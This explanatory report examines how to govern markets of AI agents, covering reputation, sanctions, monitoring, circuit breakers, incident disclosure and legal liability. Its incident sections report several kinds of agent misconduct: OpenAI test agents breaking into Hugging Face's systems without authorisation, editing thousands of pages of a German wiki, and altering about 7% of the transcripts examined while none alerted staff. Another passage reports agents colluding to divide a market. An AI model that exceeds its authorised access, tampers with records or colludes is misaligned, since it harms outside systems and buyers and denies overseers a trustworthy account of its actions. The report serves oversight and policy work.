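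If nobody can change their name, everyone can refuse to cooperate with a cheat in the next round. The cheat gains one point by cheating, then gets −1 instead of 1 in the next round, a loss of two points. Cheating therefore brings no gain on average as long as players have at least an even chance of playing the next round. But if players can change names freely, the cheat can return under a new name, pass as a newcomer and keep the extra point.

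The group can respond by making newcomers "pay their dues". Established players cheat each newcomer at first, and the newcomer puts up with it. A cheat who changes names then loses the same two points as one who is punished, so changing names gains nothing. Honest newcomers lose the points too. Friedman and Resnick prove that, in a large group where players occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement can achieve much more cooperation than this. Free name changes therefore lead to suspicion of newcomers, even when nobody is prejudiced against them.

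They also consider entry fees. A fee lets the group trust newcomers immediately, but it keeps out people who have little to gain. On the grocer's marketplace, a €600 fee would deter a small farm that expects to make €400 there in a year. A refundable deposit would be fairer, although the farm would still need €600 to spare.

They also suggest giving each person one permanent identifier for each community, unconnected to their legal name, like the website-specific codes that could limit the number of agents per owner on Moltbook. Someone with a bad reputation then can't escape it by changing names.

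The marketplace operator should therefore record offences against the supplier's business rather than against an agent ID, so that a new instance inherits the old record. It can take fines from a deposit or from money it owes the supplier. The principal is also the one who can change the agent's instructions, replace its model or stop using it. An agent told to "sell as much as possible" has no reason to respond to fines until its principal changes that instruction. The simulated firms did respond, probably because their instructions were to maximise profit.

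A principal can also start again by closing one company and opening another. This is more trouble than restarting an agent, but a fraudster may think it worthwhile. The operator could limit a new supplier to orders of €200 until it has made ten good deliveries. This limit is a mild form of dues, and it caps what a cheat can take before disappearing.

### Constitutions for whole societies of agents

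Some researchers want to design institutions for an entire society of agents, not just rules for one market. Ruan (2026), in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, objects that one agent often plans a task, carries it out and judges its own work. Ruan proposes a separation of powers. One branch sets the rules for each task, another carries it out, and a third checks the result before anyone relies on it or does anything irreversible.

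The grocer could adopt a simple version of this, in which the grocer writes the limits, the purchasing agent places orders, and a separate program compares each delivery with the order before releasing payment. The checker has to be independent, so it shouldn't run on the same model as the purchasing agent or be under a supplier's control.

Ruan's full design is far more elaborate. Agents would become "autonomous, legally identifiable business entities", and eight kinds of smart contract on a blockchain would govern them. The design also includes a court-like online organisation to hear disputes, and more than sixty specialised institutions. Participants would stake a digital token called NETX and lose their stake for misconduct. Ruan works for the NetX Foundation, whose blockchain and token the design would use, so outside tests are especially important. The main example, a payment settlement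 that crosses several borders, has been worked out as a design but not trialled. Ruan also concedes that the theory needs more work on when participants would accept such an online organisation's decisions as legitimate.

A month later, *Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) based a blueprint on the work of the sociologist Talcott Parsons, who argued that every lasting society has to obtain resources, pursue shared goals, hold its members together and pass on its values. Applying all four functions within each one gives a grid of sixteen institutions, covering areas such as production, legislation, courts and education. Ruan divided these into 64 yes-or-no items and looked for them among the agents and services built around OpenClaw, the framework behind most Moltbook agents. At most 19% of the items (about 12) were present.

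The grid is a useful checklist because it makes gaps easy to see, such as the fact that developers have built many ways for agents to pay each other and far fewer ways to settle a dispute. But the 19% depends heavily on the assumption that agents need all sixteen institutions. One of them is "kinship and socialisation", and Ruan counts its absence as a gap in five existing governance frameworks, including the EU's AI Act. It isn't clear what harm an agent market would suffer without it. The score also doesn't measure the quality of institutions, so it could rise if somebody set up a court whose rulings were ignored.

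Ruan rejects Ostrom's approach because it concentrates on particular sets of rules instead of covering every function of a society. This narrow focus is an advantage for a marketplace. Forty grocers can quickly adopt graduated sanctions and see whether fewer orders go wrong. If they used a sixteen-part society instead, they couldn't tell which part was failing.

Another objection is that Parsons expected societies to hold together, while some agents will treat institutions as obstacles to get around. Ruan replies that the grid specifies what a society needs and doesn't predict that agents will obey, so enforcement has to withstand hostile agents. This is reasonable, but the hardest part still has to be designed. The grid requires an enforcement institution without establishing how large a fine must be, who can collect it or how to stop an agent from restarting.

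Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, give reasons to be cautious about Ruan's designs, though they don't discuss them. They argue that no true society of AI agents exists yet. In their view, one would need agents with their own objectives, shared rules, real autonomy, and large numbers interacting over a long time, and existing systems have only some of these. They also warn that strict rules can suppress the behaviour researchers want to understand, that agents may find ways around penalties, and that a turn-taking rule that works for a few agents can fail when thousands flood the channel with messages.

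Lee and colleagues want researchers to build test societies where they can vary one feature at a time. This seems a better next step than drafting a complete constitution, since even the two-firm experiment left it unclear whether the fines or the notices had changed the firms' behaviour. Lee and colleagues also regard trading programs that follow fixed strategies as a society of the firms that run them, not of the programs. By that standard, a market where agents closely follow their principals' instructions is still mostly a society of grocers and suppliers, and whoever sets its rules should be accountable to them.

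### Who writes the rules, and who can object

Ostrom distinguished three levels of rules, and each level governs changes to the one below. At the lowest level, the forty grocers might cap orders at €500. The next level contains the rules for changing the cap, such as a majority vote. The highest level determines who gets a vote. It makes sense for higher rules to be harder to change, because otherwise a temporary majority could vote to exclude everyone else.

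Giving each agent a vote would be a mistake, because a supplier could win by starting a hundred more agents. One vote per business avoids that, but it would give a shop that buys €50 of lettuce a month as much say as one that depends on the marketplace. Weighting votes by turnover would let the biggest traders control the rules. The marketplace could instead require separate majorities of buyers and suppliers for any important change, so that neither side could impose one on the other.

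Both sides need a say because a self-governing group can harm outsiders. A price-fixing cartel can have clear membership, agreed quotas, monitors, graduated penalties and a quick way to settle disputes, just as Ostrom recommends. A quota that stops fishermen from emptying a lake may look identical on paper to one that raises the price of tomatoes, but they differ in their effect on people outside the group. In the simulations by Pitt and colleagues, only members who could draw on the resource had a vote, and in a market run that way, buyers would have no vote. Competition law limits what suppliers can agree among themselves, however they vote.

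The operator should also publish the rules before they apply. In the Cournot experiment, the log linked each sanction to a particular version of the governance graph. A similar log would let a firm in a real market check which rules were in force when it was fined. Publishing the rules makes them easier to exploit, because a supplier that knows the threshold can stay just below it. The operator could publish what it forbids and the penalty for each offence, but keep some details of its detection methods private.

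Publishing a rule doesn't help a supplier that is fined by mistake. Firms in the experiment could regain good standing by behaving well, but they had no way to argue that a fine was wrong. Pitt and colleagues included appeals, but the head who imposed the sanction also heard the appeal, and the outcome depended on whether the member had gone unreported for the previous 30 rounds. A first-time cheat could win an appeal that an honest member with two recent accidents would lose.

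A dairy fined €562.50 for "specialising" needs a better way to contest the fine. The operator should tell it which rule it broke and which figures triggered the fine. A person who didn't design the detector should hear the dairy's reply within a few days, and the hearing should cost the dairy much less than the fine. The grocer and other buyers should also be able to complain, since they suffer when the detector misses a cartel. If the dairy wins, the operator should return the money and remove the offence from its record, because under graduated sanctions a wrongly recorded offence would make the next fine larger.

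## Monitoring the group and responding to failures

The marketplace's plan for handling failures begins with its log, because the records have to exist before anything goes wrong. A dairy that contests a fine has to show what its agent sold and when. The operator that imposed the fine needs the same information, and so does anyone investigating why fifteen shops ran out of lettuce.

### What to record

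For every action, the log should record the time, the agent instance, the business it acts for, the credential it used and the version of the rules in force. It should also include whatever the agent had just read. If an instruction hidden in a supplier's message leads a grocer's agent to order 300 crates of tomatoes, an investigator who can't see that message may mistake the order for the agent's own error. Agents should be able to add to the log but never edit or delete it.

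The grocer and its suppliers also keep separate logs, so they need shared order numbers and synchronized clocks to match their records. After the US stock-market crash of 6 May 2010, regulators took almost five months to publish a full explanation of about half an hour of trading. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) later ordered the exchanges to build a single audit trail, but brokers didn't begin reporting to it until 2020.

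### Watching totals as well as single agents

Suppose each of the forty grocers usually spends €400 a week on lettuce, with a standard deviation of €80. One week they all spend €460. No single order looks odd, because €60 is less than one standard deviation. But if the grocers' orders normally vary independently, their total has a standard deviation of €80 × √40, or about €506. The total has risen by €2,400, or 4.7 standard deviations, so an alarm on the total would go off even though alarms on individual orders would not.

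Real orders don't vary independently, since hot weather sells salad everywhere. With a correlation of only 0.1 between any two shops, the standard deviation of the total is

€80 × √(40 × (1 + 39 × 0.1)) = €1,120

and the same rise is only 2.1 standard deviations, which would happen by chance about once a year. The operator should therefore base its alarm on how the total has behaved in the past.

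The operator can also compare the number of messages between agents with sales. If messages increase but sales don't, the agents may be stuck in a loop. Other useful measures are the share of deliveries that end in a dispute, the number of new outside services that agents contact, and the share of trade that depends on one model. A flaw in a widely used model could affect many agents at once.

### Why people can't approve every action

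Suppose the marketplace has 200 agents and each takes 30 actions an hour, such as asking for a price or placing an order. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each action can check 120 an hour, so the operator would need 50 reviewers working without a break to check all 6,000. With five reviewers, the backlog grows by 5,400 actions an hour. After an eight-hour day it reaches 43,200, which would take the five reviewers another nine days to clear even if no more actions arrived.

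Real volumes can be higher. KQED reported that in July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed an intrusion involving more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. One person spending 30 seconds on each action would need about 142 hours to read them all.

Hiring more reviewers wouldn't have prevented the lettuce shortage either, because every order was reasonable by itself. If only unusual or expensive actions need human approval, and 1% of the 6,000 actions each hour qualify, reviewing them takes half of one reviewer's time. Random checks help estimate how common a problem is but are poor at stopping it. If six of the 6,000 actions each hour are harmful, a reviewer who checks 120 of them at random will find one about every eight hours.

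Chris Painter, president of the AI evaluator METR, told Congress that leading developers relied almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their models during tests, because there was so much data (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). Federal agencies have warned developers against relying on AI monitors alone. A monitor can share a flaw with the agents it watches, so someone should regularly insert known faults and count how many it detects.

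### The crash of 6 May 2010

That afternoon, a US fund manager used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission found that high-frequency traders then passed contracts back and forth among themselves. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second period, these traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200.

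At 2:45:28 p.m., software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange detected that further trades could push the price outside a set range and stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Buyers returned and the price began to recover. The software was applying a circuit breaker, a rule that stops activity automatically when a measurement crosses a threshold. The exchange had the authority to stop trading because everyone who traded the contract had accepted its rules and could trade it nowhere else.

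Individual shares had less protection because they traded on many exchanges. When the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in a falling share, sellers could send their orders elsewhere. A market-wide halt required a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index, which was down about 9% at its lowest. Even a 10% fall would not have stopped trading, because that halt didn't apply after 2:30 p.m.

In June 2010 the SEC approved a rule for all the exchanges. If the share price of certain large companies moved 10% within five minutes, trading in those shares paused everywhere for five minutes. From 2013 this rule was replaced by price bands, which prevent trades at prices too far from a share's recent average. A 7% fall in the S&P 500 now normally stops the whole market for 15 minutes, as it did four times in March 2020.

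Circuit breakers can also make things worse. On 24 August 2015 the price bands caused 1,278 halts in 471 shares and funds, and traders struggled to value funds that held halted shares. In January 2016 China introduced market-wide halts at falls of 5% and 7%, then suspended them after four trading days because they seemed to make investors hurry to sell before the next halt.

A breaker could help the wholesale marketplace in the lettuce shortage, but how much it helps depends on its trigger. Suppose it stops sales when total orders reach 120% of the usual €16,000. If every grocer orders €800, this happens only after 24 grocers have bought €19,200 of the €20,000 stock. If it instead stops sales after five orders in a row at twice the usual size, only €4,000 of stock is sold. The remaining €16,000 is enough to give the other 35 grocers €457 each, more than the €400 they normally buy.

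### Agents that share no exchange

Now suppose the grocers' agents buy directly from many wholesalers over A2A. No single system records all the orders, and nobody has the authority to stop them all. Each business can still install its own circuit breaker. A grocer's software could, for example, hold any order more than 50% above last month's average until an employee approves it.

To detect a surge across many shops, the wholesalers could send hourly totals to a trade association, which would send back only a warning when demand was abnormal. This would keep the wholesalers from seeing one another's sales figures, which they could use to collude. The authority to act on a warning would have to come from a contract in which each business agreed in advance to cap its orders or sales. Businesses that hadn't signed could still trade freely, and orders could move to them, much as orders moved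 between exchanges in 2010.

A company that many agents depend on, such as a model host or a payment network, could stop them without such a contract. But it would also stop agents doing nothing wrong, and its customers might not want it to have that much power over their trade.

A pause between separate businesses also needs rules for unfinished orders. An exchange can freeze the orders on its own computers, but a supplier's lorry may already be on the road. The contract could let accepted orders stand, hold new ones, and still allow agents to send cancellations and safety notices. Each warning should expire after an hour unless the association renews it, so that a lost message doesn't leave a shop unable to buy food.

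### Who may stop what

The grocer and the operator should agree on these powers before they need them:

| What stops | Who can order it | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| The grocer's purchasing agent | Any employee of the grocer | Deliveries that suppliers have already accepted |
| One supplier's agent on the marketplace | The operator's duty officer | Other suppliers' sales |
| All lettuce sales on the marketplace | The circuit breaker or the duty officer | Sales of everything else |
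| All trading on the marketplace | A named senior manager | Cancellations and complaints |
| An unknown agent on the open web | Only whoever runs it | Everything, though the grocer can block its messages |

Saul (2026), who runs a team that helps customers of Amazon's cloud business respond to incidents, advises companies to draw up a decision tree in advance. It should cover what they can isolate without breaking their business and what it would cost to do nothing.

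Johnson also reported that the federal agencies want executives more involved in decisions to pause or restart a project. That seems right for restarting, when there is time to read the evidence. But it could be too slow for pausing, since most of the 2010 crash and recovery took about half an hour. An employee who stops an agent in good faith shouldn't be blamed for a false alarm.

### Undoing what the agents did

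Suppose a fault makes the grocer's agent order 30 crates of tomatoes twice. The supplier's agent buys another 30 crates from a farm to fill the second order, and the farm's agent books a lorry. If the grocer cancels only the duplicate order, the supplier is left with 30 crates it has no buyer for. A full rollback works backwards, cancelling the lorry, then the farm's sale, then the duplicate order. This requires logs that record which action led to which, and an agreement from each business on how long it will accept cancellations.

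Some actions cannot be undone, such as revealing to a supplier the highest price the grocer would pay. If an order would be expensive to reverse, the grocer's software can wait ten minutes before sending it, so that the grocer can cancel it for free during that time.

After the 2010 crash, the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those of moments earlier. They chose the 60% threshold only after the trades had taken place. An investor who had sold at a 59% loss had no remedy. A trader who had bought shares in a cancelled trade and already resold them could lose the purchase and still have to deliver the shares. The SEC later approved clearer thresholds.

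### Whom to tell, and when

The operator should first warn the businesses that can still limit their losses. It needs to tell them what happened, which orders to check and whom to call, and it can do so before anyone knows the cause. If the failure exposed customers' personal data, EU law generally gives the business responsible for the data 72 hours to notify the data protection authority.

A much larger failure tested this kind of response in 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing coordinated without authorisation and entered Hugging Face's systems. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

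| Date in 2026 | What people knew or did |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI saw early warning signs |
| 5 July | OpenAI opened a security incident after an outage, made repairs and let the tests resume |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion |
| 19 July | A security alert led OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly disclosed its role |
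| 26 August | OpenAI and outside reviewers published their reports |

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself. It reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI (2026) said in its first announcement that its own security team had discovered the activity internally. That seems to be true of the activity on OpenAI's systems, but Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI learned that it was responsible when it asked to have credentials revoked and was told they already had been.

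OpenAI went public quickly, a day after making the connection. The longer delay came earlier, because the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the message activity that colleagues had seen in May. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules about when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop or restart a test. For the most severe alerts, responders must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI also found that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the intrusion. But it had improved those monitors using what it learned from the incident, so this finding is weaker evidence than it sounds.

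### What the outside reviewers could see

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, to examine the agents' behaviour, and they published a 91-page analysis. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) noted that OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. That period leaves out the warning signs in May and the decision to go public, so most of what we know about OpenAI's response comes from OpenAI itself.

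According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*, the reviewers found that only a handful of roughly 1,200 agents considered alerting OpenAI's staff, and none did. A marketplace therefore shouldn't rely on agents to report one another. Agents had also altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts that the reviewers examined, which is a good reason to keep logs where agents can't alter them. The reviewers needed AI to read so much material, and it sometimes missed evidence or made confident mistakes.

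A second case became public on 4 September. Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd and other researchers had found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on DseWiki, a German wiki for programmers. They linked the agents to OpenAI through usernames, server records and visits by OpenAI employees. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* that the activity ran from May through June and that volunteers spent part of June deleting the pages. The researchers found the edits in late August while searching the internet for this kind of behaviour.

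*Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked German website, company reveals*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, cites two unnamed people who said OpenAI officials had learned of the episode weeks earlier and kept it quiet. OpenAI replied that it couldn't respond meaningfully to research it hadn't seen, and that the wiki activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and so would not have belonged in that report. It also denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. The point about scope is reasonable, but it means a company can publish a detailed report on one incident without mentioning another.

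### Voluntary and compulsory reporting

California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from that office said the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. Under the act, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. LawAI, a legal research institute, thought it "far from clear" whether the incident triggered the laws of California, New York or Illinois. OpenAI has since asked California to toughen its law (The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*).

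Federal law doesn't yet fill the gap. A 2022 act will require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents, generally within 72 hours, but the rule implementing it was still awaiting White House review in November 2026 (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). The rule would also apply mainly to organisations that suffer an attack, not to the developer whose agents caused it.

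Voluntary disclosure has advantages. OpenAI published far more detail than a short official form would have required, and other companies could read it. But a company has a financial reason to keep quiet. Suppose admitting a failure costs €100,000 in lost business, while being found out costs €300,000. If the chance of discovery is 10%, silence costs only €30,000 on average. A fine for failing to report would have to exceed €700,000 to make disclosure cheaper. SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which is small for a leading AI developer.

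Compulsory reports may not reach the people affected. The California Legislature exempted incident reports from the state's public records law. Confidentiality may encourage developers to be frank, but under this law alone the state could know about an incident like the one on DseWiki while the volunteers cleaning it up did not. A better rule would require two notices, a prompt one to anyone whose systems or money an agent affected and a fuller one to a regulator. Unauthorised access to somebody else's systems should trigger both, even if nobody is hurt.

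### Learning from near misses

A marketplace operator that investigates only serious losses will learn slowly. If the grocer's checks catch 49 of every 50 duplicate orders, there are 49 near misses to study for every loss. After each near miss, the operator could replay the log in a test market, change a single rule and see whether the fault recurs.

People report more near misses when reporting doesn't lead to punishment. In US aviation, a pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. A marketplace could waive fines for faults that suppliers report themselves, unless the faults cause serious harm. It could also share anonymous versions of these reports with other operators. The public AI Incident Database already collects articles and disclosures about the Hugging Face incident.

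### What an affected business can ask for

In October 2026 three US agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, published ten voluntary practices for developers whose agents act without authorisation. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which uses "super intelligence" as the US government's preferred term for AI, advises developers to open a channel where affected outsiders can report incidents. A wiki volunteer who found thousands of strange edits, for example, could report them there. Other practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly.

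The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test advanced agents, though they may also apply to businesses that use such agents. The definition of an incident is broad enough to include unauthorised payments, but it excludes actions that an attacker directed. If an attacker's hidden instruction made a supplier's agent charge the grocer twice, the supplier could treat this as an ordinary cybersecurity problem.

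In a December opinion piece for TechRadar, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) criticised the guidance for leaving victims "dangerously exposed". The criticism is fair in at least one respect, because the practices are voluntary. A developer that ignores a victim's message breaks no rule, and the victim gains no right to see the logs.

The grocer can get some of these rights by contract. SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, suggests that companies check whether their response plans cover a breach caused by a vendor's internal test, including whom to call, what to request and what they owe their customers. The grocer could ask its model host and main suppliers for a named contact, notice within 24 hours, and a copy of every log entry that involves its account. It has no contract with strangers whose agents arrive from the open web,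 so it needs its own logs and a way to block those agents.

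## Assigning legal responsibility

Suppose the grocer's agent orders trays of pasta salad, which the shop sells by weight. The supplier has run out of the usual salad, so its agent sends one made with cashew pesto. The supplier's agent leaves the allergen field on the order form empty and mentions the cashews in the notes. The grocer's agent ignores notes, because they could contain hidden instructions, and treats the empty field as "no allergens", so it prints a shelf label saying the salad is nut-free. A customer with a nut allergy eats some, spends a week in hospital and has €30,000 in lost earnings and medical costs.

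Different firms built the two agents on different models. If the supplier's agent had filled in the field, or the grocer's agent had treated the blank as missing information, the customer would not have been harmed.

### Whom the customer can sue

To win a negligence claim, the customer has to prove that a defendant owed her a duty of care, took too little care, and so caused a kind of loss that the law compensates. In a product liability claim, she doesn't need to prove carelessness, but she has to show that a defect in a product injured her.

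| Defendant | What she has to prove | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The employee who set up the grocer's agent | Carelessness in the set-up or in checking labels | The employee may have followed the instructions, and probably can't pay €30,000 |
| The grocer | That the label was false, or that nobody took proper care over it | Few |
| The supplier | That it took too little care to pass on the allergen | The warning was in the notes |
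| The firms that built the agents | That an agent was less safe than people may expect, or that a safer design was available | Each firm can blame the other's agent |
| The model developers | That the model itself was defective | The handling of empty fields may come from other software or the grocer's settings |
| The marketplace | That it was careless to make the allergen field optional | It never dealt with her |

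The grocer is the easiest party to sue. EU food law requires shops to tell customers about nuts even in food they sell loose, so she can bring a strong claim against the grocer without any evidence about how the agent works.

The firm that built the grocer's agent may also be liable, because making the agent refuse to print a label from an empty field would have cost almost nothing. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, counts software as a product. It also makes the maker of a defective component liable, so a model developer could be liable too. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the customer shows that a defect is likely. US courts are less settled on whether software is a product, though in 2025 a federal judge in Florida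 let product liability claims over a Character.AI chatbot proceed.

Suppose a court finds the grocer 50% responsible, the supplier 30%, and the firm that built the grocer's agent 20%. Under joint and several liability, the customer can collect the whole €30,000 from any of them, and they settle up among themselves. If the supplier is bankrupt, the other two cover its €9,000. If each defendant owed only its own share, she would get only €21,000. The EU directive imposes joint and several liability on businesses that are liable under it for the same damage. US states have different rules, and Tennessee's Supreme Court largely abandoned joint and several liability in 1992.

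### When the agent replaces a clerk

The law of agency deals with persons, so an AI agent isn't an agent in the legal sense. The American Law Institute's 2006 restatement of that law treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. The Ninth Circuit similarly treated Perplexity's shopping assistant as a tool.

A victim can be worse off when the harm comes from software instead of an employee. If a careless clerk had written the pasta salad's label, the grocer would have to pay even if it had trained and supervised the clerk well, because employers are liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. Software can't commit a wrong, so a grocer that set up its agent carefully could argue that nobody committed a wrong for which it is liable. Food law makes the grocer liable anyway in this case, but many other kinds of harm have no such rule.

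Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, suggests adapting the rules on employers' liability for their employees to AI agents. An employer is usually liable for an accident that a driver causes on a small detour, but not on a "frolic", a trip of the driver's own. Yao compares an agent that drifts away from its task to a driver on a frolic, and combines this rule with strict product liability. Strict product liability is essential here because an injured person can sue the driver but can't sue a program. Yao proposes that courts use the log of the interaction between person and agent to find where the agent left its task. In the pasta case, the court would need logs from two businesses that each want to blame the other.

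Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that somebody else shares the fault.

### The EU's rules for providers and deployers

The EU's AI Act sets rules for how companies build and run AI systems, and regulators can fine companies that don't comply. It doesn't give customers a right to compensation. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025.

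Under the Act, the firm that sells the purchasing agent under its own name is the provider, and the grocer is a deployer. The supplier is the deployer of a second system, which has its own provider. The Act has no special category for two systems that affect each other. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the existing definitions cover agents, though the Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary".

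Most of the Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems. These are systems used in certain regulated products or in eight listed areas, such as education and the administration of justice (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*). Buying salad isn't one of them, but a general-purpose agent is harder to classify. Under draft guidelines of 19 May 2026, such a system counts as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms. A bare disclaimer isn't enough if those uses remain foreseeable. Simon, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *AI Act Update*, describe the guidelines as "not strictly binding" but expect them to influence regulators.

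An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). It postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the eight areas and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to European Parliament Research's timeline, updated in October. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that high-risk agents can't currently meet those rules if their behaviour drifts in ways that can't be traced.

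The amendment also covers changes of role. If the grocer used its general-purpose agent to screen job applicants, it would turn the agent into a high-risk system and become its provider. The original provider would then have to supply technical documents, describe known failures and give access for testing. But Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the original provider avoids these duties if it has "clearly specified" that customers shouldn't adapt the system in this way. Providers will probably include such a statement in every contract.

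The Agentic AI Foundation's *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents* explains that a business can count as the provider of an agent that it builds and runs under its own name, so one company can be both provider and deployer. *Mind The Gap* (2026) therefore seems to go too far in arguing that the division between these roles collapses when a deployer builds an agent around somebody else's open model. The rules on human oversight are a more serious weakness. Gardhouse and colleagues find that providers of high-risk systems must design oversight measures, but deployers have no clear duty to carry them out.

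The closest thing to a rule about groups of agents is in a voluntary code of practice for developers of the most capable models. Nugteren notes in *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems* that the code lists collusion and miscoordination among the tendencies developers should evaluate. A developer could evaluate both without ever testing its model with a supplier's agent.

### Singapore, China and the United States

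In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which is voluntary. It recommends that companies assess and limit risks in advance, keep people meaningfully accountable, use technical controls and help users act responsibly. A court might treat the framework as evidence of what a careful company does, but a customer would sue under ordinary contract and negligence law.

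China's binding 2023 measures on generative AI services make companies that offer such services to the public responsible for the content, but don't cover companies that only use the technology internally. A shop's purchasing agent may therefore fall outside them. The Civil Code could be more useful to the customer. If several businesses commit separate wrongs that together cause one loss, each generally pays according to its responsibility, or an equal share if the court can't determine how responsible each one was. The grocer and the supplier might then owe €15,000 each. This helps a victim who can't work out how much each agent contributed to the loss, although she still has to show that each business committed a wrong.

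The United States has no general federal law on liability for AI agents, so the customer would mostly rely on state law. As of 4 December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The closest to this case is the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Under it, the parties would argue over whether the model or the surrounding software had produced the label. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed lapses when the new Congress begins in early January.

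| | Binding | Guidance or proposals |
|---|---|---|
| EU | AI Act as amended in 2026, Product Liability Directive, food and competition law | Draft high-risk guidelines, the Commission's answer on agents, the code of practice |
| Singapore | Contract, negligence and data protection law | Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI |
| China | Civil Code, 2023 measures on generative AI services | Voluntary technical standards |
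| United States | State liability law, including California's limit on defences | The three federal proposals |

### Prices that rise without an agreement

The two tomato suppliers who charged €55 a crate instead of the competitive €40 cost their buyers €787.50 a round. Whether they broke competition law depends on how they arrived at that price. EU law prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" between businesses, and the US Sherman Act prohibits contracts and conspiracies that restrain trade. But companies may generally watch a rival's prices and respond to them.

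People who agree to fix prices are liable even if they use software to carry out the agreement. In 2015 David Topkins, a poster seller, pleaded guilty in the US to fixing prices with rivals on Amazon's marketplace. They had used algorithms to carry out their agreement. Businesses can also coordinate through a common platform. In *Eturas* (2016), the operator of a Lithuanian travel booking system sent agencies a message announcing a 3% cap on discounts. The EU's Court of Justice held that courts could presume that agencies which knew of the message had taken part in the coordination, unless they distanced themselves from it.

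If the tomato suppliers' agents each learn from past rounds that undercutting is unprofitable, nobody has agreed to anything. The suppliers have probably broken no law, which would leave the buyers without a claim.

The suppliers face more legal risk if their agents exchange messages about prices. In *VM Remonts* (2016), the Court of Justice held that a company can be liable for an outside contractor's collusion only if the company directed the contractor, knew of the plan, or could have foreseen it and accepted the risk. A court could reason the same way about an agent. A supplier that tells its agent to maximise profit and lets it message rivals would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen collusion. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found that models given the same instruction often divided a market despite a written ban.

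Lawmakers could ban sellers from matching rivals' prices even when they haven't agreed to do so, but sellers can't avoid noticing what their rivals charge, so they would struggle to know how to obey. The UK has a more workable approach, in which its competition authority can investigate a whole market and order changes without finding that anyone broke the law.

### Registering and insuring agents

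*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports two ways to make agents accountable, as described by Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh. The law could tie each agent to a responsible human, or it could make the agent a legal person with assets to pay for the harm it does. Hadfield has proposed registering agents, which suits the first approach because victims could trace an agent to its owner, much as they can trace a car by its number plate. *Positive Alignment* (2026) describes the first approach as strict liability for developers or owners, which would free the customer from having to prove carelessness, as registration alone would not.

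Registration would help most on the open web, where a victim may not know whom to sue. It adds little in the pasta case because everyone knows who the businesses are. Registering individual agents would also be hard, since some, like the grocer's citrus sub-agent, may exist for only 15 minutes. Registering the businesses that run agents would be simpler. Fraudsters won't register, so services would have to turn away unregistered agents, including those of people with good reasons to stay anonymous.

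A registered owner may still be unable to pay. Lawmakers could require insurance, as they do for cars, but agents that share a model are harder to insure. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 agents, and each has a 0.1% chance a year of causing a €50,000 loss. The insurer expects ten losses a year, or €500,000, so each agent's share is €50. If the losses are independent, a year with more than 20 would occur less than once in 500 years. If they all come from one flaw in a shared model, the insurer pays nothing in most years and €500 million in one year out of a thousand. The average cost is the same, but the insurer needs far more money in reserve, so it will charge higher premiums.

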